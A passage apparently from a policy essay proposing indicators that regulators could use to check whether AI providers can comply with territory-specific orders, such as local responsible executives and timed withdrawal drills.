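- **A responsible executive in the territory.** The provider would need approval to replace this person during an investigation, which would make it harder to copy X's response in Brazil.
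- **Withdrawal drills.** A provider would have to show that it could cut off one model in one territory within a set time.

Much of this information is sensitive. A list of every copy of a model would help thieves, and the Commission's rules protect business secrets. Regulators could publish summaries instead, such as the number of independent companies that can shut a model down. Outsiders would have to trust the regulator's count, but they would know more than they do now.

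The drill may be the most useful indicator for the effort it takes. When the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the company shut out its American customers too. A drill would show beforehand whether a provider could carry out an order that covers only some users, making it much easier to tell a technical failure from an excuse. A provider that passed could still refuse a real order, but it could not plausibly claim that it did not know how to comply.
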